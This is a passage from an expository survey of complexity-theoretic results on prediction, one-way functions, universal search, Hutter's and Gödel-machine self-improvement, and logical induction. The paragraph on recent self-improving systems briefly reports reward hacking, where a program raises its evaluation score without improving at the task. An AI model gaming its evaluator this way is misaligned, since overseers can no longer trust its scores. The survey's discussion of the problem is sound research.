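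In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is "mildly" hard to compute on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient program gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings. Together with Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem, this implies that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when Kᵗ is not mildly hard on average.

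One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of random bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient program can usually invert this one. To find Kᵗ(x), we use the inverter to search for a program of length 1 that prints x, then length 2, and so on, and take the first length at which it succeeds.

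In the other direction, a program that computes Kᵗ can recognise pseudorandom strings, because they have short programs and truly random strings almost never do. But a program that is right on most strings might still be wrong on all the pseudorandom ones, which are very rare. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses little of the seed's randomness, so its outputs are common enough that the program cannot be wrong on nearly all of them.

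The hardness concerns rare strings and exact values. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few such programs. The string's own length is therefore almost always a close estimate. Liu and Pass show that an algorithm whose estimates are close even slightly more often than this could be used to break every one-way function.

Even when a string has a short program, finding one efficiently may be impossible. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that if one-way functions exist, some N-bit strings have fast programs of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time search finds even an N/2-bit program for them with more than negligible probability. For a million-bit string, these program lengths would be about 1,000 and 500,000 bits. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves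 that one-way functions exist exactly when near-optimal compression is hard on average for some efficiently generated source.

These equivalences may also be a route to proving that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, study a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. They compare two kinds of efficient program for deciding whether this quantity is below a given number:

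- A program that may occasionally be wrong without any warning exists only if there are no one-way functions, at least in a slightly weakened sense.
- A program that may occasionally answer "I don't know", but is otherwise reliable, exists only if EXP = BPP. This would mean that a polynomial-time program with coin tosses can solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

Both statements also hold in reverse. Almost nobody believes that EXP = BPP, and the time hierarchy theorem proves that EXP is larger than P. The only step missing between EXP ≠ BPP and one-way functions is a way to convert programs that sometimes give wrong answers without warning into programs that output "don't know" instead. Liu and Pass show that proving such a conversion is possible would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be easy.

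### Learning in Pessiland

In 1995, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians could prove. In Pessiland, the worst of them, typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions don't exist, so we would have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima show that machine learning would work very well in Pessiland, and suggest renaming it "Learnabilica".

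One of their results concerns an eavesdropper, Eve, who listens to Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob start with a shared secret of s bits and may change their internal states after every message. Eve has to predict the distribution of Bob's next message so well that she could impersonate him. In 2006, Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum proved that Eve can do this if there are no one-way functions, but their method requires her to know the programs Alice and Bob run. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this requirement by using universal extrapolation.

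Their method also needs far fewer messages. Eve's total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the secret by at most about s bits, so over m messages the excess averages at most about s/m. If m is about s/(ε²δ), the excess is above ε² for at most a fraction δ of the messages. For the rest, Eve's predicted probabilities are within about ε of the correct ones, by a standard inequality. With a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, she needs about 128,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Naor and Rothblum's bound, s/(ε⁴δ²), gives 128 million.

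Imitating a source doesn't always produce the best guesses. In the example with the 3-bit seed, the fourth bit is 0 with probability 3/4. A predictor that draws its guess with the same probabilities is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while one that always guesses 0 is right 75% of the time. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore have the learner draw many continuations and choose the action with the lowest average loss across them. For classification, this comes within ε of the best possible rule after about s/ε² examples, where s is now the number of secret bits behind the data. They prove that no learner can achieve this with fewer examples, up to a constant factor.

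All these guarantees are averages over the secret. The inverter fails on a small share of the universal machine's outputs, and a source of d bits accounts for only about 2^-d of them. The failures could therefore all fall on one source unless they are rarer than 2^-d, and making them that rare can take time that grows as a power of 2^d. If Alice and Bob draw their secret at random, the secret counts as part of the coin tosses and d covers only their programs. The running time is then polynomial, although 2^d is about 10^30 even for a 100-bit program. If an adversary chooses the secret, d may have to include it.

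### A predictor for every source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, constructed an efficient predictor that works for every efficient source, including those with unlucky secrets. They call this result the complexity-theoretic counterpart of Solomonoff's theorem. The predictor needs about s/(ε²δ) rounds for a source described in s bits. The result assumes more than the absence of one-way functions.

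The theorem assumes that an efficient randomized program can estimate Kolmogorov complexity. Given any string x of n bits and any time limit t, the program must, with high probability, return a number no smaller than K(x) and no larger than Kᵗ(x) plus a term of order log n. Such a program exists if NP is easy on average in the errorless sense, meaning that an efficient program solves typical instances and answers "I don't know" on the rest. But it can't exist if there are one-way functions, because it would distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones by giving them lower estimates. The theorem therefore depends on an assumption that something is easy, which anyone who trusts modern encryption should think false.

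The main obstacle was computationally deep strings, which have a short program but no short program that is also fast. Efficient sources rarely produce deep strings by chance, but a fixed secret can be deep, and the 2023 predictor's running time grows exponentially with the depth. The 2025 predictor divides the sequence into blocks, gives the universal machine all the earlier blocks as extra input, and recovers coin tosses that fit only the current block. Once the deep information has appeared in earlier blocks, a program can copy it instead of recomputing it, so later blocks are shallow on average.

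Even on average, the predictor takes too long to be practical. The time it needs is polynomial in t^(1/δ), where t is the source's running time and δ is the share of predictions that may fail. For a source that takes a million steps and δ = 0.1, t^(1/δ) is 10^60.

The table compares these results with Impagliazzo's worlds, as defined in Nanashima's *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (2023). The last two worlds differ only in whether public-key encryption is possible.

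| World | Problems in NP | One-way functions | Predicting efficiently generated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy on all inputs | None | Efficient for every source |
| Heuristica | Hard on some inputs, easy on typical ones | None | Efficient for every source, if δ is fixed |
| Pessiland | Hard on typical inputs | None | Efficient for typical secrets |
| Minicrypt and Cryptomania | Hard on typical inputs | Exist | Some sources defeat every efficient predictor |

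Nobody has ruled out any of these worlds. A proof that NP is hard in the worst case would eliminate only Algorithmica. Whether such hardness implies hardness on typical inputs is a separate question, and it was still open in October 2026. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) describes this question as central.

### Using the equivalence without knowing which side is true

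The equivalence between prediction and cryptography is unconditional, but a designer can't use it to decide which predictor to build. A program that assigns even odds when predicting a pseudorandom sequence is far from optimal if one-way functions don't exist, so its designer still has to assume that the generator is secure. Universal extrapolation requires an inverter, which no one has. If an inverter exists, universal search would in principle find it by running all programs in parallel.

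Impagliazzo and Levin note that the hardest one-way function could be easy to invert at infinitely many input lengths and exponentially hard to invert at infinitely many others. They therefore state separately for each range of lengths that "any given level of technology" allows either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both. Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem deals with this by using functions that need to be hard to invert only at infinitely many lengths. If no such function exists, prediction is efficient at every length.

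The alternative also assumes that the source is an ordinary computer. According to *Quantum Pessiland* (2026), some quantum cryptography may be possible without one-way functions, so a source that uses a quantum computer might remain unpredictable even if every source that runs on an ordinary computer is predictable.

Hirahara and Nanashima point out that, besides predicting, a universal artificial intelligence would have to solve optimisation problems, such as choosing the best plan, and that these may remain hard in Pessiland. Their loss-minimising learner avoids this difficulty only when it can efficiently find a good action from samples of what might happen next.

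The designer also gains more if one-way functions don't exist. In that case, the designer gets a predictor for almost every efficient source, and even unlimited computing power would add little to its accuracy on a long sequence. If one-way functions do exist, the designer learns only that some sources are unpredictable, and these may not include handwritten postcodes.

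## Allowing a constant factor and searching over all programs

For most tasks, nobody can show that a program is the best for a given machine, but people can sometimes show that it would match every rival if its machine were faster. Russell and Subramanian turned this into a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. They modelled it on how computer scientists compare algorithms, where sorting in n log n steps instead of n² counts as an advance but a slightly faster multiplication does not.

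### Matching every rival on a faster machine

Let kM be the machine M sped up k times, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on M in any environment of size n. For a route planner, n might be the number of cities. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

A faster machine could make up for any fault in a program that meets this standard, at least on large problems. A second version of the definition compares average values over a distribution of environments and needs no n₀.

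The definition assumes a faster machine instead of giving the program more time, because these programs control how long they compute. A chess program that spent k times longer on each move would run out of time and lose.

Classical optimality is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. An algorithm is classically optimal if, for some constant k, its worst-case running time on all large inputs is at most k times that of any other algorithm. Russell and Subramanian consider an environment that gives the program one input, assigns zero utility to a wrong answer, and assigns less utility to a right answer the later it comes. In this environment, a program on a machine k times faster does at least as well as another program exactly when it takes at most k times as many steps. So a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal in this environment if and only if it is classically optimal.

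For example, any correct program for adding up n digits has to read all of them, which takes at least n steps. A program that takes 5n steps is therefore optimal under the looser standard, with k = 5. This standard still requires a lower bound, as the strict one does, and only removes the need to get the number of steps exactly right.

### One program for every deadline

A program optimal for one distribution of deadlines may do badly under another. Under the looser standard, a single program can be good enough for every distribution, and Russell and Subramanian call such a program universal. To build one, we take the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The machine runs them one after another and keeps the best answer so far.

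For example, the three rules from earlier have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program runs as follows.

| Built for a deadline of | Program | Finishes at | Best quality from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | None is fast enough | 0 s | 0 |
| 2 s | Rule 1 | 0.5 s | 0.2 |
| 4 s | Rule 1 again | 1 s | 0.2 |
| 8 s | Rule 3 | 2.75 s | 0.7 |

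If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the value is 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 = 0.5525. The best sequence on the original machine scored 0.25. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, since rule 3 alone would score 0.825 × 0.7 = 0.5775 on the faster machine. The universal program scores about 4% less than that, but its designer doesn't need to know the distribution of deadlines.

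A machine four times faster is always enough. Suppose another program produces an answer after t seconds on the original machine. The next deadline on our list is less than 2t, and the program built for that deadline produces an answer at least as good. Running that program and all its predecessors takes less than twice the deadline in total, just as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than twice 8. The total is less than 4t on the original machine, so the faster machine finishes within t seconds.

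The universal program also needs a stopping rule. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If each second of computation instead reduces utility by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program stops, and the right target depends on that amount.

The construction handles uncertainty about time, but it assumes we already have the best program for each known deadline. For a menu of rules, that program is the best rule that finishes in time. For a machine that can run any program, someone would still have to prove for each deadline that no other program does much better.

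### Whether the constant or the rival comes first

Russell and Subramanian's printed definition requires the same k to work against every rival program. On a general-purpose machine, no program can meet that requirement for a task that takes more than linear time.

Suppose our program answers a yes-or-no question in n² steps, and we state that k = 1,000 and n₀ = 1,000 are enough. We can then construct a rival program whose control, its fixed set of operating rules, stores the answers to all inputs of length 2,000. It reads the input one symbol at a time, follows the matching branch of an enormous tree, and prints the answer at the end. This takes about 2,000 steps. Our program takes 4 million steps. Running it on a machine 1,000 times faster would take as long as 4,000 steps on the original machine, so the rival is still faster at this input length. At every other length, the rival can run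 our program, so it is always correct.

Choosing a larger k or n₀ doesn't help, because the rival can store the answers for a longer length. The same method works against any program whose running time outgrows every fixed multiple of n. If a task cannot be done in linear time, this is true of every program for the task, so none is optimal under the definition as it stands. The classical definition, as Russell and Subramanian print it, has the same problem. The rival could never be built, since it needs 2^2000 stored answers, but the definition covers all programs. The argument assumes that following a branch takes one step however large the program is, which is the usual convention for Turing machines.

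Choosing k and n₀ after the rival repairs the definition:

For every rival l′ there are numbers k and n₀ such that V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every n above n₀.

A given rival can store answers for only finitely many lengths, and we can now choose n₀ above all of them. But different rivals may require different values of k, so no single faster machine makes up for all the program's faults any more. The original order does no harm when there are only finitely many rivals, such as the sequences on a menu or all programs up to a certain length, because the largest of their constants works for all of them.

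Even the repaired standard is sometimes impossible to meet. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, cites Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that for some problems, every program that solves them is much slower than some other program that does. So although a finite machine always has a best program, a task may have no program that is best up to a constant factor.

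### Universal search

An optimal program in the repaired sense is known for tasks whose solutions are easy to check. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated without proof that every such task has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. The algorithm, now called universal search or Levin search, runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, until one produces a solution that passes the check.

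Universal search works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits. These steps include checking the output. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The encoding ensures that no program is the beginning of another, so the shares 2^-|p| add up to at most 1 and phase i takes at most 2^i steps in all.

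Suppose that some program p finds a solution and checks it in t steps. Universal search succeeds at the latest in the first phase in which p's allowance, 2^(i−|p|), reaches t. The allowance doubles from one phase to the next, so it is still below 2t at that point, and the phase takes fewer than 2^(|p|+1) × t steps. All the earlier phases together take fewer steps than the limit for this one. Ignoring the overhead of switching between programs, universal search therefore needs fewer than

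2^(|p|+2) × t steps.

This holds for every program p at once, including programs nobody has thought of. The factor depends on the length of p but not on the input. For a 100-bit program, which is less than 13 characters of text, the factor is about 5 × 10^30. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could then take up to 160,000 years, even if p needed only one step.

### An optimal algorithm of unknown speed

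Universal search can find settings that make a logical formula true. In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum prove a result of Gurevich that P = NP if and only if this optimal algorithm runs in polynomial time on all satisfiable formulas. If P = NP, some polynomial-time program decides whether a formula is satisfiable, and we can use it to find a satisfying setting by fixing one variable at a time. Universal search takes at most a constant times as long as this method. Conversely, if universal search needs at most n^c steps on satisfiable formulas of length n, we can decide satisfiability in polynomial time by stopping it after n^c steps and answering "unsatisfiable" if it has not found a satisfying setting.

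Universal search has been known since 1973 and fits in a page of code. If P = NP, it finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. We therefore already have an optimal algorithm for such problems, but we can't know whether it is fast without settling P versus NP.

The exponential time hypothesis is a good example. On satisfiable formulas, universal search is at most a constant factor slower than the method OpenAI used to refute the hypothesis. Universal search had therefore been a counterexample, at least on those formulas, for more than fifty years, but nobody could have known this without the new method.

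Universal search never stops if there is no solution to find. Its optimality applies to finding solutions, and telling that one exists can sometimes be much easier. For example, fast tests can show that a large number has a factor without finding one. Chen and Flum prove that if some yes-or-no problem outside P has short, quickly checkable proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers, then universal search is not optimal for merely recognising satisfiable formulas. The premise is another unproved conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP.

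### Searching for proofs when there is nothing to check

Many tasks have no quick way to check an answer. For example, the obvious way to verify the product of two n × n matrices exactly is to multiply them again. Hutter's algorithm works on any well-defined problem, meaning one we can write a program to solve, however slowly, or at least one whose answer we can specify formally. Instead of checking each answer, it requires a proof that a program is always right.

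The algorithm runs three processes side by side:

- The first process gets 10% of the time. It lists all proofs in some formal system and looks for those which show that a program p always gives the right answer and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
- The second process also gets 10%. It calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third process gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program whenever the second process has found one.

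Hutter proves that the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its last run may be nearly twice as long as needed and its earlier runs take about as long again, which makes a factor of 4, and 4/0.8 = 5. Time bounds are usually simple formulas, so on large inputs the first term dominates.

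The huge factor of universal search has moved into the added terms. The bound for c_p grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, and exceeds 10^302 steps for a proof of only 1,000 bits. If the algorithm solves the problem repeatedly, it has to spend this time only once, because the list of proofs doesn't depend on the input.

Hutter used the multiplication of tables as an example. If a method existed that took on the order of n² log n steps, his algorithm would be at most five times slower on large tables, even though nobody knew the method. A lower bound that OpenAI proved in November 2026 has since ruled out such a method for programs that only do arithmetic on whole entries. Hutter's algorithm uses a fast method if there is one, but its optimality doesn't show whether there is.

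The theorem is possible because the algorithm excludes any program whose correctness or time bound the formal system cannot prove. This exclusion avoids a conflict with Blum's speed-up theorem, but the excluded programs may be correct and faster. The algorithm would also exclude itself, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. A proof of its correctness would imply that the formal system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

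### Choosing actions by proof

An agent that acts in the world usually cannot test a plan before committing to it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* addresses this with a time-bounded version of AIXI, an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. This version considers all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

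Without a check on the estimates, the agent would follow whichever program gave the most inflated one. It therefore keeps only programs that can be proved, within a fixed proof length, never to overestimate the expected reward under AIXI's probabilities. Hutter proves that the agent's estimate is then always at least as high as that of any program that meets these conditions. Each decision takes about 2^l × t steps, and the search for proofs beforehand takes time exponential in the limit on proof length.

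The result concerns provable estimates, and the best program may not have the highest one. Suppose program A would earn 0.9 but can only be proved to earn at least 0.3, while program B would earn 0.5 and can be proved to earn at least 0.4. The agent follows B and earns 0.4 less than it would have with A. Hutter acknowledges that some efficient programs might never overestimate their earnings even though there is no proof of this, or only a very long one.

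The agent considers only programs of at most l bits, so a single constant k of about 2^l is enough for all of them, and it doesn't matter whether k is chosen before or after the rival program. But a one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, and no one could build a machine 2^8,000,000 times faster. On the original machine, the agent would still be computing its first decision long after the situation had changed.

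In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) tried to remove such constants by letting a program rewrite itself. A Gödel machine starts with any ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the processor. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that can account for the computing resources used. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as the searcher proves that doing so immediately has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

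Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", assuming the axioms are consistent. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is better has to account for those later rewrites.

The theorem only compares rewriting now with waiting, so it does not show that the resulting program is the best one for the machine. If the searcher never finds a proof, the Gödel machine just runs its initial problem solver with less time, because the proof search uses the rest.

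Some proofs should be easy to find. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial solver is time-bounded AIXI, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof shows that it is better to press the lever than to keep preparing endlessly. It should also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install. But before making a rewrite that abandoned the proof search altogether, the machine would have to prove that the search wouldn't have found anything much better. Such a proof comes close to a lower bound on all the programs the search might have found, and researchers lack proofs of that kind.

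Even a cleverer test for rewrites would miss some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers any automatic gate that always reaches a verdict on whether a new program q improves on an old program p. Suppose p prints 0 and printing 1 would be better. We can write q to first run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q prints 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects, q prints 1 and is an improvement.

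Every such gate therefore accepts some useless rewrites or rejects some good ones. The diagonal argument again proves this without a hardness assumption. It also rules out a randomized gate that errs with probability at most one third. The Gödel machine accepts only rewrites it can prove useful, so it errs by missing good ones.

Moser and colleagues also show that a perfect gate is possible if it considers finitely many proposals and scores programs only by what they do within a fixed number of steps, since it can then run them all. But such a gate can approve a chain of updates that each raise this limited score and lower the true one.

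Recent self-improving systems no longer require proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an AI agent that edits its own code, judges the new versions by experiments, and keeps an archive of those that still work. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only after a statistical test, with an error allowance that shrinks with each change. If the allowance is 2.5% for the first change and halves each time, the chance of ever accepting a useless change stays below 5%. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that a fixed test allows reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without getting better at the task. Its system also searches for better evaluators. These systems are far more practical than the original, but none can show that a better program doesn't exist.

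### Whether such large constants make the optimality empty

Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that when he told Andrei Kolmogorov about optimal search, Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract and was much more interested in Levin's reductions between search problems. Schaul and Schmidhuber write in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that the method has not been used much because the constant factor can be huge.

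Suppose a good satisfiability solver is 100 kilobytes long, or 800,000 bits. The theorem guarantees that universal search is at most 2^800,002 times slower than this solver. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2^n checks, so the guarantee is worse than brute force unless the formula has more than 800,000 variables.

Levin replies that the constants needn't be so large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin thinks we must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. Every unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time, so a good method needs a language in which useful programs are very short. Levin described it as an open question whether every algorithm for a problem such as colouring maps can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs, or whether some algorithm is so good that this is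 impossible.

Experience can shorten the useful programs. Schaul and Schmidhuber made universal search practical for some tasks by giving short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions for the domain. Training data plays much the same role in Achille and Soatto (2025). *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves that the largest possible speed-up is 2^I, where I is the number of bits the data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits could make the search about a billion times faster.

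In general, the constants can be reduced only so far. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether the slowdown could grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the length of the rival program. This would imply P = NP. For any satisfiable formula, there is a program that has a satisfying setting written into it and prints it when given that formula. The program is about as long as the formula and runs quickly. If the slowdown were polynomial, universal search would therefore find a satisfying setting for any satisfiable formula in polynomial time. Trevisan notes that the converse also holds, and that the same argument applies to the added constant in Hutter's algorithm.

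Whether the constant can be improved therefore still depends on the unproven conjecture, because removing the exponential slowdown would prove P = NP, and proving that it can't be removed would prove P ≠ NP.

Kolmogorov's complaint seems right if the aim is to build or certify a reasoner. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless k were enormous", and here k is enormous. But the result still shows that, for search problems with checkable solutions, an optimal algorithm exists and can be written down without assuming a conjecture. The difficulty is then no longer finding an optimal program but determining how fast it is, which again requires proving lower bounds.

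The designer who has one second to look for a clique in each network gains nothing from this. Universal search would hardly get past the shortest programs in that second. The existing program is right 80% of the time, but nobody knows how close that is to the best possible. When the agent bets on the digits of π, it doesn't even have a solution to check before it has to choose, so it can only compare its methods by how well they did on earlier digits.

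## Competing with every efficient method in a class

Some strong theorems about comparing methods by their past record assume nothing about computational hardness. They prove that no method in a stated comparison class does noticeably better in the long run, which is a weaker claim than that no program does better.

### Following the best of many experts

The basic results concern prediction with expert advice. In each of T rounds, N experts predict the next bit, a forecaster makes its own prediction, and then the bit is revealed. An expert can be a person, a formula or a program, and the forecaster needn't know how it works. The forecaster's regret is its number of errors minus the best expert's.

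One method gives every expert a weight of 1. In each round, the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its prediction. It then multiplies the weight of every expert that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small fixed number.

To bound the regret, we estimate the total weight at the end in two ways. It is at least the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL*) if that expert made L* errors. On the other hand, if the forecaster errs with probability p in some round, then a share p of the total weight lies with experts that erred. The total therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)), which a standard inequality shows to be at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). If L is the forecaster's expected number of errors, the final total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Combining the two estimates gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The best choice of η is √(8 ln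 N/T), which makes the expected regret at most

√((T/2) ln N).

With 10,000 rounds and 1,024 experts, the bound is about 186 extra errors. If the best expert errs 3,000 times, the forecaster errs at most 3,186 times on average. Over a million rounds, the bound rises to about 1,862, but as a share of the rounds it falls from 1.9% to 0.2%.

The bound needs no conjecture because it holds for every sequence of bits. However, the forecaster has to run all 1,024 experts in every round, and enlarging the class increases this computation much faster than it increases the bound. If the experts were all the programs of at most 100 bits, the bound for 10,000 rounds would still be only about 592 extra errors, but the forecaster would have to run more than 10^30 programs in each round.

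The coin tosses are essential. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. A forecaster that tosses no coins may be given a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its prediction. Over 10,000 rounds, it is then wrong every time, while one of the two experts is wrong at most 5,000 times.

### No predictor matches its own class

For any efficient deterministic predictor A, an efficient program B can print a sequence that A mispredicts at every bit. Suppose A takes at most n^k steps to predict the next bit from the first n. B runs A on the bits printed so far, prints the opposite of A's prediction, and repeats. To print n bits, B needs on the order of n^(k+1) steps, so it is slower than A but still runs in polynomial time. If A outputs probabilities, B prints the bit to which A assigns the lower probability.

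Anyone who knows A can still predict the sequence by running A and predicting the opposite, which takes hardly longer than running A itself. So for every deterministic polynomial-time predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong and another polynomial-time predictor is always right. No such predictor can therefore compete with the whole class. Universal extrapolation does not conflict with this, because its predictor gets more time than the source it predicts.

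This is a diagonal argument, like the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, and needs no conjecture. But it covers only deterministic predictors. To defeat a randomized predictor, B would have to work out which bit the predictor is more likely to guess, and nobody has proved that a deterministic polynomial-time program can always do that. A pseudorandom sequence would limit such a predictor to guessing about half the bits correctly, but only if one-way functions exist.

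A reasoner therefore needs more computation than the methods it is guaranteed to match. The designer's machine from the earlier example has one second to decide whether a network contains a clique. It could run ten programs that take a tenth of a second each and favor those with better records. Over 10,000 networks, it would make at most about 107 more errors than the best of the ten. This guarantee doesn't cover any program that uses the full second.

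### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to mathematical statements, where a reasoner may have to wait a long time to learn whether it was right. Their reasoner, called a logical inductor, sets prices between $0 and $1 on sentences of arithmetic every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. A separate deductive process slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

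The competing methods are programs called traders. On day n, a trader has time polynomial in n to write a trading strategy, which specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

Each day, we value a trader's holdings in every way consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, across all these valuations, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains grow without limit. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then and gains 50 cents every day afterwards.

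A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the deductive process has published "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits, so its prices must reflect such logical relationships.

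The construction of a logical inductor starts with a single known trader. Suppose this trader buys two shares of a sentence at 40 cents, sells two at 80 cents, and changes its order smoothly in between. The market sets the price at 60 cents, where the trader makes no trade. If the trader would buy at any price, the market charges $1, and the trader cannot gain.

With several sentences, an order for one may depend on the price of another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist if the orders are continuous. The algorithm uses brute-force search to approximate these prices closely enough that the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and so less than $1 in total.

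Continuity is needed because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, the market would lose money at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price can't switch from buying to selling without reaching a price at which it doesn't trade.

The algorithm next combines all polynomial-time traders into one firm. It first puts each trader on a budget of b dollars by scaling down orders that could lose more. For every k and b, the firm then carries out a fraction 2^−(k+b) of the orders of trader k with budget b. The firm can lose at most $2 in total. If any trader could gain without limit, the firm could too. But the inductor uses the firm's strategy to set prices at which the firm gains less than $1 in total, so no trader in it exploits the market.

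The theorem that a computable logical inductor exists requires no assumptions about computational hardness. The inductor's price for each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1.

Logical inductors also learn patterns long before the deductive process confirms them. For example, a very slow program might print 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for each n, but proving it may require running the program for millions of days. For large enough n, the inductor still prices the nth sentence close to $1 by day n. If it kept pricing such sentences too low, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying them and waiting for their proofs.

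For late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents only if no method with the same running time as the inductor can predict the digits better than chance. Ordinary cryptographic assumptions don't guarantee this, because they concern polynomial-time programs and the inductor is slower. We can therefore build the inductor without an unproven conjecture, but we need one to show that its price tends to 10 cents. If some efficient method does predict the digits, the inductor's prices will eventually reflect those predictions.

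The inductor has to be slower than its traders. Suppose its prices could be computed in polynomial time. A trader could then compute today's price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" before writing its order. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells. Either way, the trader gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process proves or disproves the sentence, and it can repeat this forever. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the trader computes the price beforehand and writes an order that doesn't vary with the price.

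Logical induction is a weak theory of how well a reasoner does with limited time. Trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1 makes up only 2^−1001 of the firm, so the proof allows it to gain nearly 3 × 2^1001 dollars before the firm's total gain reaches $1. An inductor can also set arbitrary prices for the first billion days, since a trader's profits over a fixed period are finite. It therefore need not price any particular digit of π sensibly on any particular day.

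No choice of algorithm removes this weakness entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. With such a function, we could decide whether any sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while also searching for a day on which the sentence's price is too low for a theorem. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because its price then settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the function can't exist. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave the running time of their algorithm unspecified, because it depends on how one lists the traders and the candidate prices, and they call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

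### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

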